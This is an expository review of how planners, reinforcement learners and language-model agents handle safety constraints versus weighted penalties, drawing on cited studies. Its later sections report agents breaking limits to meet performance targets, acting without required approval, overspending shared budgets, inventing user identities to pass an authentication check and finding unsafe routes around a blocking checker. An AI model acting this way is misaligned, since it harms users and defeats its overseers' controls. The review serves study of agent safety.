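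All the weights in this experiment were 1, and the truck had no optional goals that could compete with the animals' goals. The remaining harms were therefore unavoidable in this task, and they do not measure how often a planner gives up safety for extra utility. No planning benchmark seems to measure that. Such a benchmark would have to vary the weights of safety goals alongside optional rewards and count the requirements that planners drop.

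Some researchers want agents to break rules when enough is at stake. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) gives utilities to both goals and norms, and the agent follows the plan with the highest total. The paper argues that an agent may be better off violating a norm that would prevent it from achieving an important goal, so for rules of this kind, dropping a requirement whose weight is too low is intended.

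Timing can also weaken a weight. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) assigns each violation a penalty but discounts penalties that come later. With a discount of 10% per step, for example, a violation with a weight of 10 counts for only about 1.2 if it occurs 20 steps later. A planner could then accept an immediate gain that leads to a later breach, even though it would refuse that gain if the breach were immediate. The paper acknowledges that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable.

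Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, show how much the order of priorities matters. Their simulated self-driving car gets 1 to 3 penalty points for breaking a traffic rule. In normal mode it minimizes penalties first and travel time second, and in emergency mode it reverses that order. On one trip, the normal plan takes 67 units of time and has no penalty points. The emergency plan takes 30 units and gets 15 points for entering a prohibited road and speeding on all four stretches.

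In emergency mode, the penalties only decide between equally fast plans, so raising a penalty from 3 points to 3,000 would not stop the car from breaking a rule that slows it down. Tummala and Inclezan therefore treat rules about pedestrians and stopped school buses differently. They raise the penalty for breaking these rules to 50 points and add a hard constraint that rejects any plan with a penalty that high, so the 50 points serve only to identify the rules that the constraint enforces.

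They compared this system with an earlier one that ignored all rules in its emergency mode. In six of 13 traffic scenarios, the new system's emergency plan was longer because the car stopped for people. In one of these, with pedestrians crossing ahead, the car drove on without stopping under the earlier system's plan. Under the new plan, it stopped at the crossing but drove there at 85 mph where the limit was 25.

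The speed limit is still a soft rule, so the planner drops it to save time. Its choice of 85 mph over 65 mph is possible because the two speeds tie in the model. Any speed at least 20 mph over the limit incurs 3 points, and any speed above 55 mph takes the same time. A hard rule about pedestrians is of limited use if the planner may drop the rules that make it possible to stop for them.

### Penalties and constraints in machine learning

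Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, face a similar choice. They can subtract a penalty for unsafe behavior from the reward or set a limit that the program must stay within. Their results are only indirect evidence about planning, because learned behavior is rarely guaranteed to be optimal.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for constraints over fixed penalties when a requirement is not negotiable. They give a simple problem in which no penalty produces the right answer. The task is to minimize cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit between 0 and 1. At the best *x*, sin *x* equals the limit, so a limit of 0.5 gives *x* = π/6.

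Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty means minimizing

cos x + c sin x.

On this interval the curve bends downward at every point, so its minimum is at one of the ends. When *c* is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin *x* is 1 and breaks the limit. When *c* is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin *x* is well within the limit but cos *x* has its worst possible value. When *c* is exactly 1, the two ends tie, so no value of *c* puts the minimum at π/6.

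The rover has the same problem if the designer charges for each unit of energy instead of giving the reserve a weight. With 8 units, no bonus and a charge of *c* per unit, the main options score as follows:

| Plan | Energy used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Null plan | 0 | 0 |
| Image1 | 5 | 3 − 5c |
| Image1, Sample1 | 8 | 8 − 8c |

The designer wants the middle plan, the most valuable one that leaves 2 units unspent. It scores higher than the null plan only if *c* is below 0.6, and higher than the larger plan only if *c* is above 1.67, so no value of *c* meets both conditions. The rover uses all its energy when *c* is below 1 and stays parked when *c* is above 1. Attaching a weight to the reserve itself avoids this, because a plan receives the full weight for leaving 2 units unspent and nothing extra for leaving more.

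Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge limits to the argument. For convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one, a suitable penalty exists under standard conditions, although someone still has to find it. They also accept penalties for real preferences. But tuning can take a lot of computation. In an example that required a neural network to use at most half of its connections, finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, while a method that adjusted the penalty during training needed one. They add that lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning, whereas anyone who checks can see that a stated limit has been relaxed.

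Other work confirms that a penalty cannot be judged by its size alone. In an experiment in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), reducing the cost assigned to falling into a hole required a larger penalty weight to get similar results. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the violation, typically match the constrained problem exactly only if the weight grows without limit. Large weights can also make learning less stable and the resulting behavior too cautious.

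*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) has the closest counterpart to a dominance weight. It proves that a large enough penalty gives a form of approximate safety. The result for an optimal planner is stronger, because a large enough weight completely rules out the breach if some plan can avoid it.

A hard limit does not necessarily reduce performance. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) first train a backup controller to return a robot to a small region known to be safe. While the robot works, a separate layer changes any proposed action that would prevent the backup from succeeding. In tests with a wheeled robot keeping to its lane and a quadrotor flying through a loop, they report 100% safety and better performance than every method they compared with theirs. The safety guarantee assumes the designer knows exactly how the robot will respond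 to each command.

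## What happens when a hard constraint cannot be guaranteed

The main objection to hard constraints is that together they can rule out every plan. Suppose the rover is at location 1 with 5 units of energy, and only location 0 is within radio range. One hard constraint requires the rover to finish within range, and another requires it to keep 2 units in reserve. Driving to location 0 uses 4 units and leaves 1, so no plan satisfies both. The planner reports failure and the rover stays where it is, which breaks the rule about radio range even though nobody decided that this rule mattered less than the reserve.

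A plan that does nothing always satisfies Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints, but a moving car has no such plan. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a test in which a self-driving car is traveling at 9.5 meters per second when its planner receives false information that two vehicles have appeared about 12 meters ahead and are approaching slowly. The test limits braking to 3.5 meters per second squared, so the car would need about 13 meters to stop even if the vehicles stood still. According to the planner's information, the car will hit one of them whatever it does. A planner with a hard constraint against collisions would return no plan, although braking hard is clearly better than not braking.

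### Comparing plans rule by rule

One option is to rank the rules instead of making them all hard. Under a strict priority order, the planner compares two plans on the most important rule first and considers the next rule only if they tie. This is also called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries compare words letter by letter in the same way.

In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) list the eight possible outcomes when a plan can keep or break each of three rules. The table applies their ranking to the stranded rover, with radio range as the first rule, the reserve as the second and Image1 as the third. The score adds 4 for keeping the first rule, 2 for the second and 1 for the third.

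| Rank | In range | Reserve kept | Image1 | Score | Example with 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 | None |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 6 | None |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 5 | Take the image, then drive to location 0 |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | 4 | Drive to location 0 |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | Take the image and stay |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | 2 | Do nothing |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | 1 | Take the image and the sample, and stay |
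| 8 | No | No | No | 0 | Drive to location 2 and back |

The planner now has an answer, which is to take the image and return to location 0. The scores put the outcomes in the same order as the ranking because each weight exceeds the sum of all the lower ones:

wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₙ.

This is enough because the most important rule on which two plans differ decides which plan scores higher. The plan that keeps this rule gains *w*ᵢ, and the other can gain at most the sum of the lower weights, which is less. This weighting extends the dominance weight from a single requirement to a whole list.

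Veer and colleagues weight the rules by powers of a number *a* slightly above 2, which lets them add a tie-breaker. With *a* = 2.01 and three rules, the weights are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, so the first exceeds the sum of the other two by 2.07. The tie-breaker is the average margin by which the plan keeps or breaks the rules, and it can change the score by at most 2.01, which is too little to reverse the ranking.

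Their planner for self-driving cars uses the weights to save time. Checking every combination of *N* rules separately could require solving 2ᴺ optimization problems, but with a single score the planner solves only two. It picks the best of 7,776 rough trajectories in under 0.04 seconds and then refines it. In simulation, the whole process ran about 7 to 10 times per second. The refinement can stop at a trajectory that is better only than similar ones, so the car may still miss the highest-ranked one.

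### Breaking the rules as little as possible

In robotics, minimum-violation planning is the search for a plan that breaks the rules as little as possible. The standard example is a car whose lane is blocked. It has to cross into another lane to reach its destination, and the planner should keep it there as briefly as possible. The algorithm in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* finds a route that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, and for the shortest time.

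*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) measures a violation by the parts of the trajectory that would have to be removed for the rest to comply. The level of unsafety is the total duration of those parts multiplied by the rule's weight. If a car spends 4 seconds in the wrong lane and that rule has a weight of 2, the level is 8. The planner adds up the levels of rules in the same priority group and compares the groups lexicographically.

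It compares only trajectories that reach the destination, so reaching it is a hard constraint and the safety rules are soft. For the rover, this approach could make Sample3 compulsory and let the planner use the energy reserve if necessary. If every route to the destination breaks an important rule, the planner still picks one of them rather than stopping short. A designer who would rather abandon the task than break a safety rule has to rank the task below the safety rules, as the table above does with Image1.

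Some minimum-violation planners use no strict order. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) gives each rule or task a reward and maximizes the total. This is additive utility again, and it protects a safety rule only if the rewards satisfy the inequality above. The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines a prioritized safety specification that combines the two ideas by sorting rules into ranked levels and giving each rule a weight.

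Censi and colleagues' rulebooks go further and have no concept of an invalid plan. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed limit rule could measure the time spent above the limit, and a rule against hitting people could measure the kinetic energy transferred to them. If a collision is unavoidable, braking still reduces the violation of the second rule.

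Measuring the violation also changes the stranded rover's plan. If the reserve is a yes-or-no rule, the drive back already breaks it, so the planner uses the last unit of energy on the image. If the planner instead measures how far the reserve falls short, driving straight back leaves a shortfall of 1 unit and taking the image first leaves 2, so it skips the image.

Weights are less reliable for keeping rules in strict priority order when violations vary in degree. If a violation of a high-priority rule can be arbitrarily small, so can its weighted penalty, and the penalty for breaking a lower-priority rule may then be larger. Weights can reproduce the strict order if violations come in whole units up to a known maximum. Otherwise, the planner may have to compare plans one rule at a time.

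A rulebook can leave two rules unranked, in which case the planner may choose freely between a plan that does better on one and a plan that does better on the other. Designers can later rank the two rules, or add new rules with the lowest priority, without reversing any earlier preference. At the time, the self-driving system at Censi and colleagues' company, nuTonomy, used about 15 rules. They estimated that fully covering the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups.

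In a collision test by Censi and colleagues, the ranking of collisions determined which vehicle the car hit. When the planner treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed but without being at fault. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not set such priorities alone, and that those concerning safety and liability belong in public regulation.

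### Choosing among plans that all break a principle

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, apply a similar idea to ethical principles. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes their agent, Ethan. In an emergency, a planner proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it affects. Ethan then ranks the plans by the principles they violate, using a policy written for that kind of situation.

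Suppose a failing drone can come down on a parked car or on a busy road. If the policy ranks harm to people as worse than damage to property, Ethan picks the car. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) uses model checking, a technique that examines every possible run of a program, to prove that the agent follows its policy. The proof shows that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one. If every plan violates a principle, it carries out the least unethical.

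The proof covers Ethan's choice among the plans it receives. If the planner never proposes landing in an empty field, or labels the busy road as deserted, the agent can cause avoidable harm and still satisfy the theorem. Dennis and colleagues therefore claim only that the agent chooses the available plan it believes is most ethical. The policy must also rank the principles sensibly, which model checking cannot establish. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying ethical properties throughout a system's development, with configurable priorities and an explanation of how the system resolved each conflict.

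### When every action carries some risk

Uncertainty can make a single hard constraint impossible to satisfy. Suppose the rover is parked below a slope where rocks sometimes fall. If it stays, it has a 0.99% chance of serious damage and achieves nothing. If it drives off to pursue its four goals, it has a 1% chance of damage and an expected utility of 16. A hard constraint that the rover must never suffer damage rules out both actions.

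A planner that always puts the lowest risk first keeps the rover parked. It gives up 16 units of utility to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. It would make the same choice if the goals were worth 16 million, or if the difference in risk were one in a billion. Two actions rarely have exactly the same risk, so the planner almost never compares their goals, and tiny errors in the risk estimates can determine what the rover does.

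A designer can instead set a limit on risk and let the planner pursue goals within it. The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, each action leads to the possible next states with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The constrained version adds a limit *d*:

maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total violation] ≤ d,

where E is the average over all possible outcomes. If a violation counts as 1 and can happen at most once, its expected total is simply its probability. With a limit of 1%, the rover may drive off and collect its goals.

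If the limit is on the expected amount of violation, the agent can trade risk for reward up to that limit and has no reason to stay further below it. If violations can vary in size, it can also trade frequent small ones for rare large ones. A 1% chance of speeding for 100 seconds counts the same as a certainty of speeding for 1 second, because the expected speeding time is 1 second in both cases. A designer who cares about the difference has to limit the probability of a severe violation separately.

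A limit can also be impossible to meet. If the designer allows a risk of only 0.5%, neither of the rover's actions qualifies and the planner again has no answer. One remedy is to choose the action with the lowest risk, but only when no action meets the limit. Because the strict order applies only in those cases, it does not keep the rover parked in ordinary conditions.

The remaining option is a finite penalty for damage. The rover drives off if the extra utility exceeds the penalty multiplied by the extra risk:

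16 > 0.0001 × penalty.

It therefore drives at any penalty below 160,000 and stays at any penalty above it. These are the results for the two actions:

| Rule for choosing | Rover's choice | What the agent may trade |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of damage allowed | No valid action | Nothing |
| Lowest risk first | Stay | Any amount of goal value for any reduction in risk |
| Risk of at most 1% | Drive | Safety for goal value, up to the limit |
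| Risk of at most 0.5% | No valid action | Safety for goal value, up to the limit |
| Penalty of 100,000 | Drive | Safety for goal value at a fixed rate |
| Penalty of 1,000,000 | Stay | Safety for goal value at a fixed rate |

### Penalties for dead ends

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) studies the choice between finite and infinite penalties in detail. A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal, as when a rover's wheel breaks while it still has a rock to visit. Planners for uncertain problems usually minimize the expected cost of reaching the goal. If every policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) has some chance of hitting a dead end, this cost is infinite for all of them, so the planner cannot use it to tell good policies from bad ones.

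Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone with an expensive ticket to a concert in another city who remembers it only on the day. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so a finite penalty *D* makes sense. For climbers on Mount Everest, a dead end may mean death, so Kolobov and colleagues give it an infinite penalty. The planner then maximizes the probability of reaching the goal and uses expected cost only to break ties.

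Even the finite penalty needs a careful definition. Suppose the only action in some state costs ε(*D* + 1) and reaches the goal with a small probability ε. Otherwise it leads to a dead end. The expected cost is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε,

so a state that still offers some hope costs more than a dead end. Raising *D* does not help. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and pay *D* whenever continuing would cost at least that much on average.

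In another of their examples, a risky action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while a safe action costs 3 and always reaches it. The expected cost of the risky action is 1 + 0.5*D*. If *D* is below 2, giving up at once has the lowest expected cost. Between 2 and 4, the agent takes the risky action, and above 4 it takes the safe one. At exactly 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3, so a planner may pick the risky one even though it fails half the time.

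Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem of this kind has a threshold above which a finite penalty *D* leads to the same policies as an infinite one. The threshold can be very high if two policies differ only slightly in risk, as with the parked rover, where it is 160,000. They know of no principled way to choose *D* in advance, but they write that a suitable value is usually easy to guess. In their tests on 21 problems from two competition domains, a penalty of 500 always gave a policy that was also optimal under the infinite penalty, and planning was at least ten times faster with the finite penalty.

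Above the threshold, the penalty agrees with the strict order, so a very large penalty has the same drawback that the agent gives up any amount of value for a tiny reduction in risk. A dead end is also defined by the goal, which may have nothing to do with harm. A rover that damages its camera on the way to a sample can still reach its goal, so the penalty does not apply. A designer who wants to prevent the damage has to count it as a failure too.

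### Budgets and conditions that depend on chance

Some guarantees are possible even under uncertainty. Mguni, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, separate resource limits from safety conditions. Their learning agent tracks its remaining budget *b*. Before each step, it blocks every action that would use more than *b*, and afterwards it subtracts the amount used. The budget starts at zero or more and no permitted action can take it below zero, so the agent never exceeds its budget, whatever happens in its environment.

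This guarantee requires the agent to know how much of the resource an action will use before taking it, and to have an option that uses none. If one of the rover's drives normally uses 4 units of energy but occasionally uses 6, the planner has to block it whenever fewer than 6 remain. If the rover's heater uses energy even when it is parked, blocking actions is not enough to keep the rover within its limit.

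Safety conditions such as avoiding a collision depend on what happens after the action. Mguni and colleagues check them with a predictive shield, which simulates several short futures and rejects an action if the prediction enters a forbidden state. The shield can miss a danger that lies beyond its horizon or that happens not to occur in the simulations. If an action has a 1% chance of disaster, 20 independent simulations will all miss it about 82% of the time.

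In tests with a simulated running robot, the MINT method and a simpler learner each used their full budgets of 50, 100 or 200 interventions without exceeding them. MINT scored much lower under this guarantee, though, averaging 196.5 with the budget of 200 and 1,650 with no limit.

Another test set insulin doses for one simulated diabetes patient, with a hard budget of 40 interventions a day. MINT kept blood sugar in the target range 90.9% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the simpler learner. Two constrained learning methods, which penalized interventions instead of blocking them, reached only 11.1% and 11.9%. But PPO, the standard algorithm behind one of them, reached only 12.6% even with the hard budget. Mguni and colleagues therefore do not blame the constraint method for the poor results, and they note that PPO and the two constrained methods made far fewer updates during training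 than the others.

An inventory test gives somewhat better evidence because PPO itself did well there. With a hard budget, it met 98.6% of customer demand. The version that penalized interventions met 61.5% on average, although its five training runs varied widely. Mguni and colleagues explain that a penalty can discourage interventions the task needs.

Every method in the insulin test used the same shield against low blood sugar, and none let blood sugar fall below the target range. But 44% of test runs with one of the constrained methods ended early because blood sugar was dangerously far above the range. The agent had given too little insulin, which the shield did not guard against.

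## Whether language-model planners keep hard constraints

A symbolic planner keeps a hard constraint because its search rejects every plan that breaks it. A language model generates a plan token by token from the text so far, with no step that rejects violations. A hard constraint is part of that text, so it makes a compliant plan more likely but does not rule out plans that break it.

People still use language models as planners because they accept ordinary language and can solve some problems that symbolic planners fail to solve by search. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and two symbolic planners 48 block-stacking problems, many of them deliberately very complex, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. GPT-5.2 solved all 48, while the better symbolic planner solved 22.

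A language model may break a constraint because nobody stated it, because it is no longer in the text the model works from, or because the model gave a goal more weight. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, stressing a constraint's importance does nothing if the constraint is no longer in the text.

### Dangers that nobody stated

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests unstated constraints with a benchmark called DESPITE. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife with a child nearby. The robot can achieve this goal by putting the knife on the table, where the child can reach it, or by shutting it safely in a drawer.

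DESPITE adds a danger counter *d* to an ordinary planning problem. Some actions have a danger condition and an increment δ. If the condition holds just before action *aᵢ*, the counter changes to

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δ(aᵢ),

and otherwise it stays the same. It starts at zero, and a plan is safe only if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero. Placing the knife on the table raises the counter if the child is near the table. The counter works like the recorded fact that kept the rover out of the sand, with one difference. The formalism also allows negative increments, for actions such as cleaning up a spill, and a plan could then cause a danger, offset it and still finish at zero.

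A symbolic planner whose goal includes the counter cannot return the plan that leaves the knife on the table. The language models were given the goal, the actions and facts such as "child near table", but not the counter or the danger conditions, so they had to infer the danger.

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models, 18 of them open-source, on 1,044 tasks. These are the results for four of the five models that found valid plans for more than 90% of the tasks:

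| Model | Tasks with a valid plan | Valid plans that were also safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | About 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 90% | 48.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to find a valid plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but it produced dangerous plans for more than 28%. The researchers picked these tasks from a pool of 12,279 because a panel of seven models found them difficult, so the failure rates are probably higher than they would be on typical tasks. They ran the proprietary models in November 2025, and newer ones may do better.

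They also measured how often a plan avoids danger regardless of whether it works. To do this, they ran each plan in a simulation that made any unmet precondition true before the action took place. The share of tasks that a model completes safely was close to the product of two rates:

safe completion ≈ valid plans × danger avoidance.

Among the open-source models, the rate of valid plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while danger avoidance stayed between 38% and 57%. This suggests that larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans were valid. A score that counts only safe completions can therefore make a model look more careful when only its ability to produce valid plans has improved.

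DESPITE shows what happens when a designer relies on the language model to supply a rule, but it does not show models breaking rules they were given. A symbolic planner could not supply the missing rule.

### Constraints that disappear from the context

An agent (here, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task) can also lose a rule it was explicitly given. The model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. On a long task, the software running the model replaces earlier text with a summary, which may include the goal and progress but omit what the agent must not do.

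Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested whether five language models keep hard constraints in simulated office and computing tasks. In one task, the agent has to restore a failing online service. It may prepare to return to an earlier version of the software but must wait for the release owner's approval to make the change. Working from a summary that left out the approval rule, the agent made the change without approval in all 25 runs, but it never did so when the summary kept the rule.

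In the main experiment, the researchers independently varied whether the rules were still in the context, whether a forbidden action was available and whether the agent was under pressure to finish. Each row below covers 300 runs, half of them with high pressure:

| Rules in the context | Forbidden action available | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.33% |
| No | No | 0% |
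| No | Yes | 55% |

The two rates are zero because an agent cannot carry out a forbidden action that is unavailable, so the informative comparison is between 9.33% and 55%. In ten other kinds of task, all with high pressure and a forbidden action available, agents violated constraints in 62% of 250 runs without the rules and in none of 250 runs with them. Without the rules, the rate ranged from 30% to 92% across models.

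In four of these task types, shortening the context led to violations only when the summary omitted the rules. The violation rate was 0% with the full context, 0% with a summary that kept the rules and 87% with a summary that omitted them. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend storing the rules separately from the history that the software compresses. They removed the rules deliberately, so the experiment measured what happens after a rule disappears, not how often ordinary summaries lose one.

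Pressure to finish the task had a smaller effect, raising the violation rate from 49.3% to 60.7% when the rules were missing and a forbidden action was available. But the agent could always complete the task by permitted means, so it never had to choose between the goal and the rule. The study is therefore strong evidence about rules the agent no longer has, but weak evidence about whether an agent will break a rule to reach its goal.

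A symbolic planner would also break a rule deleted from its problem description, but the description does not lose rules while the planner searches.

### Limits that compete with a target

A test of whether a goal can outweigh a constraint must give the agent something to gain by breaking the constraint. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) presents 828 cases in which agents make economic decisions such as trading shares or setting wages. For the same decision and limit, the pressure to break the limit came from a user who asked for the violation, from another character in the scenario, or only from the agent's performance objective.

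None of the eight models exceeded a limit on the size of an investment when a user asked them to. When the agent had a target for returns but no request to exceed the limit, two models exceeded it in 92% and 94% of the cases in which they acted, and two others did so in more than 30%. The refusals suggest that the models could recognize a breach when the request drew attention to it. They do not show whether the models weighed the limit against the target in the other cases or failed to consider it.

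A longer test comes closer to showing a trade-off. Agents made decisions over 30 periods, with a memory of earlier ones, while their performance target rose in one set of runs and stayed the same in a matched set. Some agents complied at first and began to break the rules as the target rose. A symbolic planner with a weighted safety requirement has a similar threshold for breaking it, which a designer can calculate. For a language model, the designer has to find the threshold by experiment, and it may change with the wording.

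A profit objective does not always lead to violations. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents ran competing coffee roasters in a simulated market. When they maximized net income with no fixed target, no agent traded with or messaged its rival.

Agents can also fail to apply a limit they can look up. In an experiment in *EAIR* (2026), several agents dealing with customers shared a compensation limit of $40 per quarter. Each could approve payments of up to $20 without asking anyone. The agents exceeded the shared limit in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of these the excess came from individually permitted payments by several agents.

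Agents overspent in this way in 70% of runs under mild pressure to meet performance targets and 86.7% under strong pressure. Since the rate was already high under mild pressure, much of the problem seems to have been a failure to add up the payments. The extra spending did not help the agents meet their service targets, which they met only 7.3% of the time in both conditions. A planner with a cost bound adds up the total at every step, so it would have rejected the payment that broke the limit.

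Other evidence suggests that models sometimes break rules they can recognize. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios in which breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint could help meet a performance target. When later asked to judge their own actions, the models often called them unethical. This makes it less likely that they didn't know the rules, although they may not have considered them until asked to judge their actions.

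### Travel plans that cannot meet every request

*Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tests more directly what a model gives up. It first gives models a trip to plan on a fixed budget, then adds a preference, such as eating a certain cuisine a given number of times "if possible". The budget is too low to cover the preference, so the model should drop the preference, but GPT-4o broke the budget in 59% of the 134 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 61.9%.

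Much of the overspending in these figures may have been poor planning rather than a choice to sacrifice the budget, a hard constraint, for the preference, a soft goal. In the same study, GPT-4o and Llama also planned a separate set of 120 trips where every requirement could be met. When given all the requirements at once, GPT-4o still broke the budget 48% of the time and Llama 56%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of trips differ.

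*HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports a similar weakness in ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Budgets caused 45% of its failures on a travel-planning benchmark. The departure and return days typically use 40–50% of the money, so dividing the budget evenly between days does not work.

The order of the instructions also mattered. On the trips where every requirement could be met, GPT-4o kept to the budget 63% of the time when the budget came last, but only 47% when another requirement followed it. A symbolic planner enforces a hard constraint wherever it appears in the problem description. Both models in this study date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current models.

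Sometimes the right response is to report that no acceptable plan exists. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes an agent that discovers no train can meet its deadline. Under low pressure, it puts the safety constraint ahead of finishing the task and refuses. A symbolic planner reports failure in the same situation regardless of pressure.

### Training on plans that a verifier has checked

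One remedy is to train the model to follow constraints. Fan and colleagues wrote safety rules, such as never overloading a ferry, as PDDL3 constraints for four kinds of planning problem. They generated 1,000 training problems of each kind, solved them with a symbolic planner and checked the solutions with the program VAL.

The models learned to imitate the solutions to half of these problems. For the other half, they wrote their own plans and received a reward based on VAL's verdict. The rewards followed a strict order:

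unreadable plan < broken safety rule < impossible action < missed goal < success.

During training, a plan that broke a safety rule late received more reward than one that broke it early, but always less than a safe plan that missed the goal. Other planners use this kind of priority order to compare plans. Here it affected which plans the model learned to produce and was not used to filter its output afterward.

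After training, the larger model, Qwen3-14B, solved between 88% and 100% of new problems of each kind, up from at most 2%. Only one of its 200 test plans broke a safety rule, compared with four of 200 for a smaller model, Llama-8B. When the researchers described the problems to Qwen3-14B in ordinary language instead of PDDL3, the number of its plans that broke a rule rose from one to eight.

These rates of safety violations are low, but they don't guarantee safety and may be slight underestimates. VAL stops at the first error, so it would miss a safety violation that came after an impossible action. All the training problems had solutions that met both the goal and the safety rules, so the models weren't trained to report that no safe plan exists.

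Fan and colleagues also connected the trained Qwen3-14B to SafePilot, a system that checks each plan and prompts the model to try again if it finds an error. The success rate rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. With the untrained model, SafePilot reached only 25%, because rejecting bad plans does not make the model able to write good ones.

### Checking each action from outside

A checker can guarantee that hard constraints are kept if it has final control over which actions are carried out, which the checker in U-Define does not have. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a separate program called the executor has that control and treats the model's proposals as untrusted.

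In one paper's main example, a robot on the Moon has to repair a power unit, and the only working spare part is inside another unit that is switched on. Removing the part permanently damages the connector, so the robot needs approval from Earth, which takes about five minutes. A language model might propose removing the part before Earth replies.

The executor applies a different rule to each kind of action:

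- It allows a reversible action unless it knows that one of the action's preconditions is false.
- It allows an irreversible action only if it knows that all of the action's preconditions are true.

Approval from Earth is a precondition for removing the part, so the executor blocks the removal until approval arrives. If the executor does not know whether a precondition holds, it looks for the least resource-intensive set of measurements that could determine this in time. If no such set exists, it stops and identifies the action it cannot safely carry out.

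Huang and colleagues prove that the robot never takes an irreversible action with a false precondition, whatever the model outputs, as long as the robot's measurements are correct and its actions have no unexpected effects. The executor starts with trusted facts and adds only what it has measured, never facts from the model's output or the inventory record. After each action, it updates the facts that the action could have changed, and marks them as unknown if the measurements are inconclusive. Everything it counts as known is therefore true, and it allows an irreversible action only when all of the action's preconditions are known.

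In 21,000 simplified simulated missions with accurate sensors, the executor allowed no hazardous action. A more permissive rule, which let any action proceed unless a precondition was known to be false, allowed a hazardous action in about 7% of missions. These missions used a search program with deliberately inserted faults instead of a language model.

In 58 more detailed simulations, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote the plans. The executor withheld 23 irreversible actions with unverified preconditions, 19 of which the model had proposed without prompting from the researchers. Again, the robot took no hazardous actions. Under the permissive rule, the robot carried out all 21 such proposals in 36 runs, and eight were hazardous.

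With the executor's precautions, the median mission took 1.10 times as long as its fastest successful run, compared with 1.50 times under a rule that verified every action's preconditions. Blocking sometimes also protected the goal. In one delivery task, under the permissive rule, the robot put cargo on an occupied stand, and the cargo fell where the robot could not retrieve it. The robot completed that task in five of seven runs with the executor and in two of nine under the permissive rule.

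The proof holds only if the sensors are accurate. When the researchers made 5% of observations wrong, two of 1,000 missions included a hazardous action, and with 10% wrong, four did. The executor protects only preconditions that someone wrote down, and it applies the strict rule only to actions that someone classified as irreversible.

### What happens after a checker blocks an action

Blocking an unsafe action does not give an agent a safe way to finish its task. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and found only one system, Agent-C, that replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. The other approaches block the action or abort the task, and none produces a new multi-step plan that follows the rules.

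In one study, a checker intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions by language-model agents, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identities to get past an authentication check, and others found a different unsafe route after the checker blocked the direct one. A search that applies the constraint to whole plans would instead look for a route that the constraint permits.

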